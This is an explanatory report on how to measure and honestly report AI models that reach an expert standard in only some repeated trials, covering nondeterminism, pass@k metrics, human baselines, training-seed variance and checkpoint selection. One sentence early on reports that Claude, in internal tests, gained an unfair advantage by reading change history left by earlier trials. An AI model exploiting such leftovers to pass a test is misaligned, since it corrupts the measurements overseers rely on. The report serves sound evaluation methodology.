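# Reporting AI results that reach expert level in only some of the repeated trials

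## What it means to reach expert level in some trials but not most

When developers and outside testers score an AI model on work that trained professionals do, such as repairing software or reading medical scans, they usually want to know how it compares with those professionals. This is difficult partly because a language model rarely does the same thing twice. Given the same job ten times, it may match a specialist three times and fail the other seven. A tester could report that as expert-level performance or as a 70% failure rate, and both statements would fit the count.

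A *task* is one piece of work with a fixed statement and a fixed scoring method, such as "repair this bug so that these tests pass". A *trial* is one complete, independent attempt at a task, always from the same starting state, so ten trials at the bug need ten fresh copies of the broken program. Without fresh copies, one trial can help another. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the change history that earlier trials had left. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" and "trial" in nearly this way. Other writers say "test item" for a task, and "run", "sample" or "attempt" for a trial.

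A *fine-tuned model* is a general model trained further on examples or rewards from one field. DeepSWE-preview, for instance, is the general model Qwen3-32B trained further for programming. The *expert standard* is the score or judgement, chosen before testing, that a trial must reach to count as expert-level. A hospital might require at least as many correct readings as its median radiologist makes on the same scans.

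### Why trials of the same task come out differently

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one of them. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software draw less probable tokens more often, and at a temperature of zero it always takes the most probable one.

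Temperature zero should therefore give the same text every time, but in practice it does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

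The answers vary because a computer rounds as it adds, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The number of other people using the server can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers came out identical, though the model ran more slowly. A tester who reaches a model through its maker's servers cannot make this change, and it would not help much in estimating a success rate, since ten identical answers carry no more information than one.

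Much expert work calls for an *agent*, a model that works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. A small difference between two trials can grow as the loop continues. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified ten times with every combination of three models (two of them fine-tuned for coding), two agent programs and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 trials. Two trials of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text.

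In two trials at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B began a repair to the web framework Django with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One trial then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", which led to a search inside a single file and eventually to a patch in the wrong place that broke the program. The other continued with "Let me check the Django source code", which led to a search of the whole directory and a correct repair. Bjarnason and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a change of wording decides the outcome.

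With nothing changed between runs, each model's overall score, the share of the 500 tasks it solved, differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Results on single tasks vary far more, because lucky and unlucky trials largely cancel out over 500 tasks. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the spread, and with one of the two agent programs it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score by about a third, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

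Long tasks leave more room for a trial to go wrong, even when an agent is very good at every step. Suppose an agent has a 96% chance of getting each of 32 successive steps right and cannot recover from a mistake. It will finish only about 27% of its trials.

Results can also vary with the computing environment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* examines Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that each run in a container, an isolated computing environment. Under strict memory and processor limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, often when a brief spike in memory use shut the container down. Without limits, only 0.5% failed this way, and the model's score was 6 points higher. Only part of that gain is random variation of the kind seen between trials. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra room mostly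 prevented crashes, and the score stayed within the noise. Beyond that, the agent could use heavier methods that the limits had ruled out, which amounts to a different test. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but it calls this anecdotal and has not measured it.

When another AI model grades the trials, scores can also vary because that model can give the same answer different grades.

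A single trial is weak evidence about how often a model succeeds. If a model with a 30% chance of completing a task succeeds on its first trial, a tester who stops there cannot distinguish it from a model with a 95% chance. The same model will fail three trials in a row about a third of the time, which may lead a tester to conclude that it cannot do the task at all. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental members, therefore asks evaluators to run several trials per task and record how many they ran.

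### Terms for counting successes

The results of several trials can be combined into a single number in several ways. The flight-rebooking agent in the last two rows of the table below comes from Schmid (2025), *Pass@k vs Pass^k*. The formulas come later, with the discussion of how success is spread over tasks and trials.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | The share of trials that reach the expert standard | Three successes in ten trials make 30% |
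| Minority success | A success rate above zero and below one half | 30% is minority success; 0% and 60% are not |
| pass@1 | The chance that one new trial succeeds, which the success rate estimates | A coding agent that repairs half of all bugs at the first attempt has a pass@1 of 50% |
| pass@k | The chance that at least one of k trials at a task succeeds | An agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time has a pass@3 of 97% |
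| pass^k (say "pass power k") | The chance that all k trials at a task succeed | The same agent has a pass^3 of 34% |

Both figures for the rebooking agent correctly describe the same behaviour. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the choice between such metrics changes what the test measures, and wants evaluators to state which one they used. A high pass@k helps little if the user cannot tell the good attempt from the bad ones.

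Fine-tuned models show similar gaps. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4% when it ran in the agent program that its developers had used in training. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. The difference between the last two figures means that on about 37% of the tasks, five trials would produce at least one success and at least one failure. Devstral-2, a larger model that its developer had also fine-tuned for coding, had a pass@1 of 63.5% in the better of its setups, but the share of tasks with mixed results was still about 27%.

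### Three questions behind "expert-level"

A reader who meets the phrase "expert-level" in a report may take it as an answer to any of three questions:

- Has the model ever met the expert standard?
- Does it usually meet the standard, meaning in more than half of its trials?
- Does it meet the standard every time?

Claims that a model has reached expert level, always reaches it, or usually reaches it need different evidence. One genuine success shows that the model has reached expert level, even if it fails every later trial, and one genuine failure shows that it doesn't reach it every time. Whether it usually does depends on its success rate, which one trial can't establish and ten trials can estimate only roughly (see the section on uncertainty). Even ten successes in ten trials don't show that a model always succeeds, because a model with a 95% chance of success per trial will get ten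 out of ten about 60% of the time.

A test from April 2026 shows that a model can succeed at a task without doing so reliably. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers a general model made by Anthropic. The model took over a simulated company network, an attack of 32 steps, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. No model had completed the whole attack before. These results show that the model can complete the attack, but they don't show that it usually does. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so even the three successes don't show that the model could take over an actively defended network.

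In the same evaluation, the model solved 73% of "expert-level" capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. "Expert-level" here describes the difficulty of the challenges, not how consistently the model performs. A hurried reader could easily apply the phrase to the network attack too.

Newer models still do not dependably complete tasks they are able to do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from three companies five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. The consistency measure may also explain part of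 this result, because it counts a model that fails a task all five times as perfectly consistent.

### Two examples

The following sections return to two invented examples. In one, a fine-tuned model attempts a single expert task ten times and reaches the expert standard in three trials.

In the other example, two models, A and B, each attempt 100 tasks, ten times per task. Each model succeeds in 300 of its 1,000 trials, a success rate of 30%. Model A has a 30% chance of success on every task, while Model B solves 30 tasks every time and never solves the other 70.

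Models A and B are an extreme case of a problem that Rabanser and colleagues describe. An average score cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the same research, makes this point to NIST, the American standards agency. Most real models probably fall between A and B.

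### Who reads the results, and what they ask

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports, as well as the technical staff who run the tests. These users make different decisions and have different questions.

Whether a 30% success rate is good depends on the stage of development. Anthropic advises developers to begin with tasks that the agent mostly fails, to find out "Can we do this at all?" At that stage, 30% is good news. Once the agent passes nearly all of these tasks, the tasks move into a suite that developers rerun after every change to check "Can we still do this reliably?" A 30% success rate there would mean that something had broken.

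Safety assessors who study a dangerous ability, such as attacking a network, mostly ask whether the model has ever shown it, because an attacker who can try ten times needs only one success. This reasoning is weaker when a failed attempt alerts a defender or uses up something scarce. When assessors check a safeguard, such as a rule against deleting a customer's records without permission, they ask whether the agent follows it every time.

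Regulators may need to know whether a system can reach expert level at all or how reliably it does so, depending on the rule they apply. The first question matters when a rule attaches duties to a dangerous ability, and the second when regulators are deciding whether to approve unsupervised use. In established safety engineering, "every time" means a very low tolerated failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a rate too low to check with ten trials.

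Buyers usually want to know whether the model will do the job on most days, and how useful that is depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output, but unacceptable working alone. A company that puts an agent in front of its customers needs something closer to success every time. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

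## Setting the expert standard before the trials begin

Testers can usually defend several different expert standards, and the choice among them can change a success rate from 60% to 0% even when the model's work is the same. So they should write the standard down before they run any trials. A tester who sets it afterwards can too easily pick the one that gives the expected result.

### Which experts

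An expert standard has to name a profession and a level of experience, because there is no single human level to test against. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a baseline of adults with at least an upper secondary education, sampled to represent the wider population. That suits a test of general abilities, but it would set a very low bar for repairing software or reading medical scans, which most adults can't do. A sample of everyone alive could be even easier to match because, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out, it would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline.

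The expert standard should also state how well the experts know the particular job. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR asked outside contractors to fix problems in one of its own code repositories. The repository's maintainers fixed the same problems 5 to 18 times faster. On one problem, the maintainer took 20 minutes and got full marks, while the contractor took 113 minutes and scored 0.25 out of 1.

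METR's contractors are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they were new to this code. A model could match them and still fall far short of the maintainers. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares them to new hires or freelancers. That standard may suit a company that buys freelance work, but a company that wants to take work off its senior engineers needs a higher one.

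The choice of participants can also change the expert standard. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) discusses common faults in human baselines, including the use of a few experts who happen to be available. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of participants from online platforms, who may be much more comfortable with technology than the workforce they represent. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) finds that a surprising number of tests claim to measure human-like performance but use no human data.

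### How many experts

The number of experts matters most when the bar is the best expert's score. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge which experiments are worth running, used the best human attempt as its expert baseline. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, and at least two of them attempted each task.

Suppose a model is exactly as good as the experts, so that its scores follow the same distribution as theirs. If two experts and the model each attempt a task once, each of the three scores is equally likely to be the highest (leaving ties aside), so averaged over many tasks the model will beat the better expert only a third of the time. This falls to a sixth with five experts per task and to one in eleven with ten. A model that equals the experts will therefore beat their best attempt in only a minority of trials, and that share will shrink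 as the tester adds experts.

If the bar is set at the median expert instead, the same model would pass it about half the time however many experts took part. Adding experts would only make the median more reliable. With two or three experts, one person's bad day can still change the median a lot.

### Time, tools and pay

Wei and colleagues also discuss the fault of unequal conditions. *TasteVal* gives each expert the same computing and time budgets and the same AI coding model, Opus 4.8. It forbids them to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, the skills under test. It also pays them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before they start, which probably raises the expert standard, since experts should do better when they have just read the literature.

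Pay can have the opposite effect. METR offered its contractors bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than others. Kwa and colleagues found that this encouraged people to guess quickly, or to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Often, fewer than half of the attempts at a longer task succeeded. Although METR paid for up to eight hours per task, the task length at which contractors succeeded half the time was about 1.5 hours, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low. An expert standard based on all these attempts would have been too easy to meet. For reasons like these, testers who follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, are expected to report how they recruited their human participants and what resources those people had.

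### Where to put the bar

Once the experts have finished, the tester uses their results to set the expert standard. The choice of standard can affect how many of the model's trials count as expert level, as an invented example shows. Five experts and one model attempt the same task. The program everyone starts from scores 0, and the task designers' reference solution scores 1. The experts score 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2. The model's five trials score 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1.

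| Bar | Score needed | Model trials that reach it | Expert attempts that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mean of the experts | 0.56 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Reference solution | 1.0 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Best expert | 1.2 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Every row uses the same five trials of the model, but reporting only the first row would show the model succeeding in most of them, and reporting only the third would show it succeeding in fewer than half.

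Small changes to the bar can have the same effect. If a sixth expert scores 1.4, the median rises to 0.65 and the mean to 0.70. The trial that scored 0.6 now fails by either measure, and the model's success rate drops from 60% to 40%. Any threshold on a continuous score creates this problem, because trials just above and just below it are nearly equal in quality, but one counts as a success and the other as a failure. Testers should choose one main bar in advance, publish the raw scores, and show the success rate at a few nearby bars. If the conclusion changes within that range, they should report that.

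The highest expert standards are the hardest to interpret. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a set of machine learning research problems, compares models with the best human-designed method for each problem. Those methods average 42.6 points across its 12 areas, compared with 26.3 for one DeepSeek-V3.2 result. A research group may have spent months on a leading method, so the gap doesn't show that a professional with the model's time limit would have outscored the model.

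Some work has no automatic score, and people must judge it. In METR's repository test, maintainers gave each solution one of four marks: 0 if it needed fundamental changes, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before they could accept it, 0.75 if they could accept it despite small quibbles, and 1 if they could accept it as it stood. OpenAI's model o1 averaged 0.875 over six trials at one problem. Only two sets of marks give that average:

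- Three trials scored 1 and three scored 0.75. The success rate is then 100% if "acceptable" is the bar and 50% if "acceptable as it stands" is.
- Five trials scored 1 and one scored 0.25. The success rate is then 83% at either bar.

Judges may also disagree with each other. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* collected human responses to common tests with a single "correct" answer for each question, and found high levels of disagreement between the people and the answer keys. If a panel sets the standard, it helps to show the same panel some experts' work, unlabelled, and record how often it passes.

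### How often experts reach the bar themselves

*RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024), a test from METR, shows why the experts' own success rate has to be reported alongside the model's. It sets seven tasks in machine learning research engineering. One is to make a training script run faster without changing its behaviour. Another is to repair a language model whose embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, are in the wrong order. A third is to build a text predictor without using division or exponentiation. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting program, a score of 1 matches the reference solution, and higher scores are possible.

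Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. About 13 attempts produced no measurable gain. The other 82% scored above zero, but only 24% of all attempts, or about 17, matched or exceeded the reference solution.

The fine-tuned model in the first of this report's two examples reached the expert standard in three of ten trials. If the standard was a reference solution like those in RE-Bench, which experts reached in 24% of their attempts, the model's 30% success rate looks poor compared with 100% but not compared with the experts' rate. Ten trials are far too few to show that the model is better than the experts, and they give no grounds for calling it worse. Reporting that a model "falls short of expert level in 70% of trials" is misleading if experts fall short in 76% of theirs.

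The comparison should use expert attempts at the same task. The 24% figure pools about ten attempts at each of seven tasks, and the reference solutions may not be equally hard to match.

The experts' 24% is also hard to interpret because most of the 61 experts made only one attempt. It could mean that a quarter of them reach the reference reliably, or that all of them reach it a quarter of the time. The same ambiguity arose between Models A and B, with tasks in place of people. The experts' scores vary because of both luck and differences between people, whereas ten trials of one model at one task vary only by luck. Asking the same person to repeat a task would not separate the two causes, because people remember what they did. Giving each expert several similar tasks would help, but it would take considerably more of their time.

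### The chance that a model trial beats an expert attempt

A success rate records only whether each trial cleared the bar. The *probability of superiority* uses all the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen model trial scores higher than a randomly chosen expert attempt at the same task, with a tie counting as half a win:

probability of superiority = (pairs the model wins + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

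The five model scores and five expert scores in the invented case make 25 pairs.

| Model trial | Expert attempts it beats | Ties | Wins counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **13.5 of 25** |

The result is 54%. At 50% neither side tends to win, so this model is roughly level with the experts, although it reaches the reference solution in only one trial in five.

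The statistic treats a narrow win and a wide one alike. Its 25 pairs come from only ten scores, so the 54% is very uncertain, and adding the sixth expert lowers it to 45%. When a test has several tasks, the tester should compute the figure for each task and then average, because a model's score on an easy task can't be meaningfully compared with an expert's score on a hard one. The statistic also can't replace a fixed standard where the work has one. If a repair must pass every safety check, it doesn't help that the model's failed repairs score higher than most of the experts' failed repairs.

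### Comparisons at equal total time

A model can often make many attempts in the time an expert needs for one. Wijk and colleagues therefore also compared AI agents and experts given the same total time per task. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the best agents.

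Nobody worked for 32 hours without a break. Each side could spread its budget over several attempts and count only the best, so 32 hours could mean four eight-hour attempts by experts or sixteen two-hour trials by an agent. This is a best-of-k comparison, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains how to calculate it:

1. Run the agent 24 times on each task, for two hours each time.
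2. Draw 16 of the 24 scores at random, allowing repeats, and keep the highest. This imitates one 32-hour budget.
3. Repeat the draw many times, and use the spread of the highest scores to compute a confidence interval.

Using the highest score assumes that someone can tell which attempt was best. On most RE-Bench tasks, the agent can measure its own score. On one, the Scaling Law Experiment, it must predict the best settings for a large training run from much smaller runs, and it never sees how well it did. For that task, Google DeepMind uses the mean score instead of the highest.

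An agent can have a high best-of-16 result, or a high pass@k, even if it rarely succeeds. For example, an agent with a 10% chance of success per trial has a pass@16 of about 81%. The fourfold lead at two hours therefore shows what agents could produce within a time budget when someone kept the best result, not that most of their trials beat an expert.

### Where models stand on RE-Bench now

The RE-Bench comparisons between agents and experts used models from 2024, and newer models do far better. In their September 2026 review, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later results for this comparison, but two other sources show part of the improvement.

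In November 2025, Google DeepMind ran the 32-hour procedure on five of the seven tasks, leaving out two that need internet access, and compared the results with the original human scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three. Its overall score was substantially below the level at which Google DeepMind would raise an alert about automated AI research.

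METR counts a single trial as a success if it reaches the average score of the expert attempts that lasted seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page tabulates METR's run logs and gives single-trial success rates of 1% for o1-preview, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its tracker in February 2026. By this standard, GPT-5 succeeded in a minority of trials and Opus 4.6 in almost all of them.

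METR's bar is probably lower than the reference solution, which only 24% of expert attempts reached, so the 97% is probably not the share of trials that match the reference. However, the experts could use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised their scores and hence the bar. The figures also cover only seven tasks, all with clear automatic scores, so they don't show how a model would do in the less orderly parts of research.

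### Leaderboards as a baseline

A tester can avoid recruiting experts by using the results of a past competition. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 machine learning competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate predictive model. It scores each agent's entry against the original leaderboard and awards any medal the entry would have won.

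These medals are relative standards, and the share of teams that earn one depends on how many compete. Bronze goes to the top 40% when there are fewer than 250 teams, but only to the top 10% when there are 1,000 or more. The leaderboard has many more human results than a tester could afford to commission, but they come from whoever chose to enter, and the tester has no control over the entrants' skill or effort.

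Agents had 24 hours and one graphics processor per attempt, while human teams often had weeks. But in many cases the agents could use newer methods than the original entrants had. Chan and colleagues also had to rebuild some of the test data, though they checked that sample entries and gold-medal entries still scored about as expected.

OpenAI's o1-preview, in an agent program designed for Kaggle, gave these results over 16 runs of the whole set:

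| Bar | Share of attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Above the median team | 29.4% |
| Any medal | 16.9% |
| Gold medal | 9.4% |

By definition, about half of human teams finish above the median. The agent did so in only 29.4% of its attempts, which is worse than a typical entrant, partly because about 17% of its attempts produced no valid entry. But it won gold in 9.4% of its attempts, while only about 1% of teams win gold in a competition with 1,000 teams. This comparison is rough, because gold goes to the top 10% in fields of fewer than 100 teams. Still, the agent seems to have failed more often than an ordinary team and also to have come near the top more often, and measuring it against a single bar can't show both.

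The choice of human comparison also matters. The agent averaged seven gold medals per run of the 75 competitions, and a person needs five to qualify as a Kaggle Grandmaster. Chan and colleagues mention this but warn that not all of the competitions originally gave medals. They call the medal rate a demanding measure because only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different competitions.

These results are also out of date. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the best MLE-bench score rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026, so the leading agent now wins a medal in most of its attempts.

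## Deciding what counts as a trial and which trials count

After setting the expert standard, a tester has to decide what to repeat. Running one model ten times and training ten models to run once each both give ten scores, but the two sets of scores measure different things. The tester also has to decide how to treat trials that go wrong in unusual ways, such as through a crash or cheating. Either decision can move a success rate from below one half to above it, so both belong in a plan written before the first trial.

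### What each kind of repetition shows

A tester can repeat a test at four levels.

| What the tester repeats | What stays the same | What the results show |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to one question | Model, prompt and settings | How often the model answers this question correctly |
| A whole agent run | Model, agent program, task and starting state | How often this system completes this task |
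| The training, with a new training seed | Base model, data and training settings | How often the recipe produces a model this good |
| The test, with new tasks of the same kind | Model and agent program | Whether the result carries over to other work in the field |

When a model answers a question in a single piece of text, each new answer is a complete trial. But if a tester lets an agent work for an hour, saves its progress and runs it ten times from that point, all ten runs share the same first hour. They show how often the agent succeeds from there, which may be very different from how often it succeeds from the beginning.

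A trial should cover the whole system that the claim describes. Some agent programs make several attempts internally, choose one and submit it. That process is one trial, because a user would receive one result. If the tester instead chooses the attempt by looking at the scores, the figure is a best-of-k result.

Changing the agent program creates a different test. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of its tasks with one agent program and 34.9% with another. Pooling the runs would give a success rate of about 49%, which describes neither system.

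Repeating the training matters because training also involves chance. The training seed fixes random choices such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. Developers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, during training, and usually test and release one of them. Running one checkpoint ten times can't show whether the same training method would produce an expert-level model again, because all ten results come from a single round of training.

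Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to read scans, and the model reaches the expert standard in eight of ten trials. Those trials are the right kind of evidence if the hospital plans to use that checkpoint. But if it plans to retrain the model every year, or a second hospital wants to copy the training recipe, somebody needs to train several models and test each one. Training with three seeds and running ten trials on each model would give 30 trials, but the sample size for a claim about the recipe would be three, one for each trained model.

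Testing on new tasks matters for a similar reason. The hypothetical model that reached the expert standard in three of ten trials attempted only one task. Another hundred trials of that task would make the 30% estimate more precise but would provide almost no evidence about its success rate on other tasks.

### How much one model's scores vary between runs

Most papers on agents report a score from a single run of each task, according to Bjarnason and colleagues, whose 60,000 trials showed how much such scores can vary. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored between 28.8% and 32.4% in ten runs with identical settings, so a developer who ran it twice without changing anything could report a gain of more than three points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about nine runs of each system to reliably detect a true difference of two points, and 36 to detect one point.

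A year earlier, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reported larger swings on smaller tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed, which controls how the software draws tokens, and not the models themselves. They found standard deviations (typical distances from the average) of 5 to 15 points. Variation was greatest on two mathematics competitions with 30 and 40 questions. With 30 questions, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

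The upper end of that range is hard to explain by luck on separate questions, because the standard deviation on a 30-question test can't exceed about 9 points if the model's luck on one question doesn't affect the others. The larger figures may be the gap between the best and worst runs, or something may have affected whole runs at once. Either way, the gains reported for several published methods over one small DeepSeek model fell within that model's own variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. The models had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and are now old, but a 30-question test is still as coarse.

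### How much scores vary between training runs

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model of about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. For several weeks they tried to raise its accuracy by changing the training data. Then they trained one version three times, changing only the seed.

| Training seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
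|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The average score has a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three runs. Three runs give only a very rough estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The best and worst seeds differed by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or the recipe that the researchers had tested. Comparing the seeds overturned five conclusions they had already written down. One effect survived, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training, because they had measured it across 15 separately trained models.

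A test of 1,000 questions also has sampling error, since another 1,000 questions would give a somewhat different score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put that error at plus or minus 3.4 points and point out that papers usually report only this kind of error. It doesn't measure how much the score would change if the developer trained the model again.

In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with seed 42 seemed to improve steadily as the training set grew to 2,600 examples. The gain from 2,000 to 2,348 examples was statistically significant on the test questions. When the team retrained the model at all four training-set sizes with three new seeds, the average results were almost identical at every size.

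A standard deviation can also hide how the scores are distributed. Two of the Greek models scored within 0.2 points of each other, and the third fell far below them. The recipe might usually work and sometimes fail badly, but three seeds are too few to establish how often. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) used 15 seeds for each of two training methods: full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In one comparison, ten of the 15 LoRA models scored below the worst fully fine-tuned model. Most of the gap between the averages remained after the best and worst fifths of the seeds were dropped, so a typical LoRA model was also worse. A report on a fine-tuning recipe should therefore list the score for every seed.

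The effect of the random seed varies greatly between tasks. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a much older and smaller language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests. The standard deviation across seeds (labelled "VAR" in the paper, although the formula takes a square root) reached 18.2 points on SuperGLUE's version of RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), 12.8 on COPA (choosing a likely cause or effect) and 12.2 on MultiRC (answering questions about a passage). It was only 0.07 on QQP (deciding whether two questions mean the same thing). The amount of training data explained little of the difference between tasks.

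Models trained with different seeds can have similar accuracy and still answer individual questions differently. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, average accuracy was 68.4% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, but two models trained with different seeds gave the same answer to only 79% of the questions. If a hospital retrained a model that reads scans, the new version might score the same as the old one but make mistakes on different patients.

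The spread between seeds also depends on the training method. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) compared three ways of adapting the same small model. On one test, three seeds of the new method, ART, scored from 68.4% to 83.2%, while the seeds of each of the other two methods stayed within 1.6 points of each other. In *AQLoRA* (2026), a study of another fine-tuning method, a 7-billion-parameter model's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points across three seeds. A tester can't assume that the 4.4 points from the Greek model apply to a different project, and has to measure the spread again.

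Training runs that use the same seed can produce different models. Three AQLoRA training runs with one seed varied as much as six runs with different seeds, because the training software did not give exactly repeatable results. This is a problem for anyone who wants to recreate a model exactly, but it also means that repeating the training with one seed can reveal some of the variation.

The report should also state how much of the training each trial repeated. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated only the last stage of one method, starting three times from the same partly trained model, and got accuracies of 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2%. It warns that these results don't measure the variation across full training runs. Repeating the earlier stages might have produced a larger spread.

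### How choosing the best checkpoint inflates a result

A training run can produce dozens of checkpoints, and trying several seeds gives a developer even more models to choose from. Releasing the best one is reasonable, but its score will usually be too high, because it came first partly by luck.

Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints, each with a 30% chance of reaching the expert standard in any trial. The developer runs each checkpoint ten times and reports only the best result. The chance that at least one checkpoint succeeds in six or more of its ten trials is about 38%. The developer could then announce a model that reaches expert level in most trials, even though no checkpoint has more than a 30% chance of doing so in any one trial. In ten new trials, the chosen checkpoint would succeed three times on average.

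Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of the gain from choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint is luck. They used 75 training runs, most of them on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. They split the test questions in half, chose the checkpoint that scored highest on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher than the final one on the half used to choose it but only 0.05 points higher on the other half, so almost the whole gain came from luck.

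Choosing checkpoints on questions kept apart from the test removes this bias, though it doesn't ensure a better model. Chang and colleagues did this in 60 of the mathematics runs, choosing checkpoints by their accuracy on roughly 300 separate questions. The chosen checkpoints scored 0.01 points higher than the final ones on average, with a confidence interval from −0.33 to +0.35.

The choice made more difference in *ParetoRSI-Gym*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026). They had AI agents collect data to fine-tune small models in mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science. Each agent worked for five rounds and received practice test results after each one. The reported scores come from separate final tests that the agents never saw. The table shows the average results for Claude Code, an agent program running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, across three base models with three training seeds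 each. The first and last figures are averages calculated from the published scores.

| Checkpoint reported | Change from the base model on the final tests |
|---|---|
| The last one | about +1.0 points |
| The one with the best average on the practice tests | +2.3 points |
| The best one for each field, chosen on the final tests | about +4.1 points |

All three figures come from the same training runs. The 2.3 points are a fair result for a developer who chooses by the practice tests, since the final tests were not used in the choice. The 4.1 points combine the best scores of different checkpoints, and no single model achieves them. Wang and colleagues say clearly that nobody could deploy this combination, but a reader who saw only the 4.1 could easily miss that.

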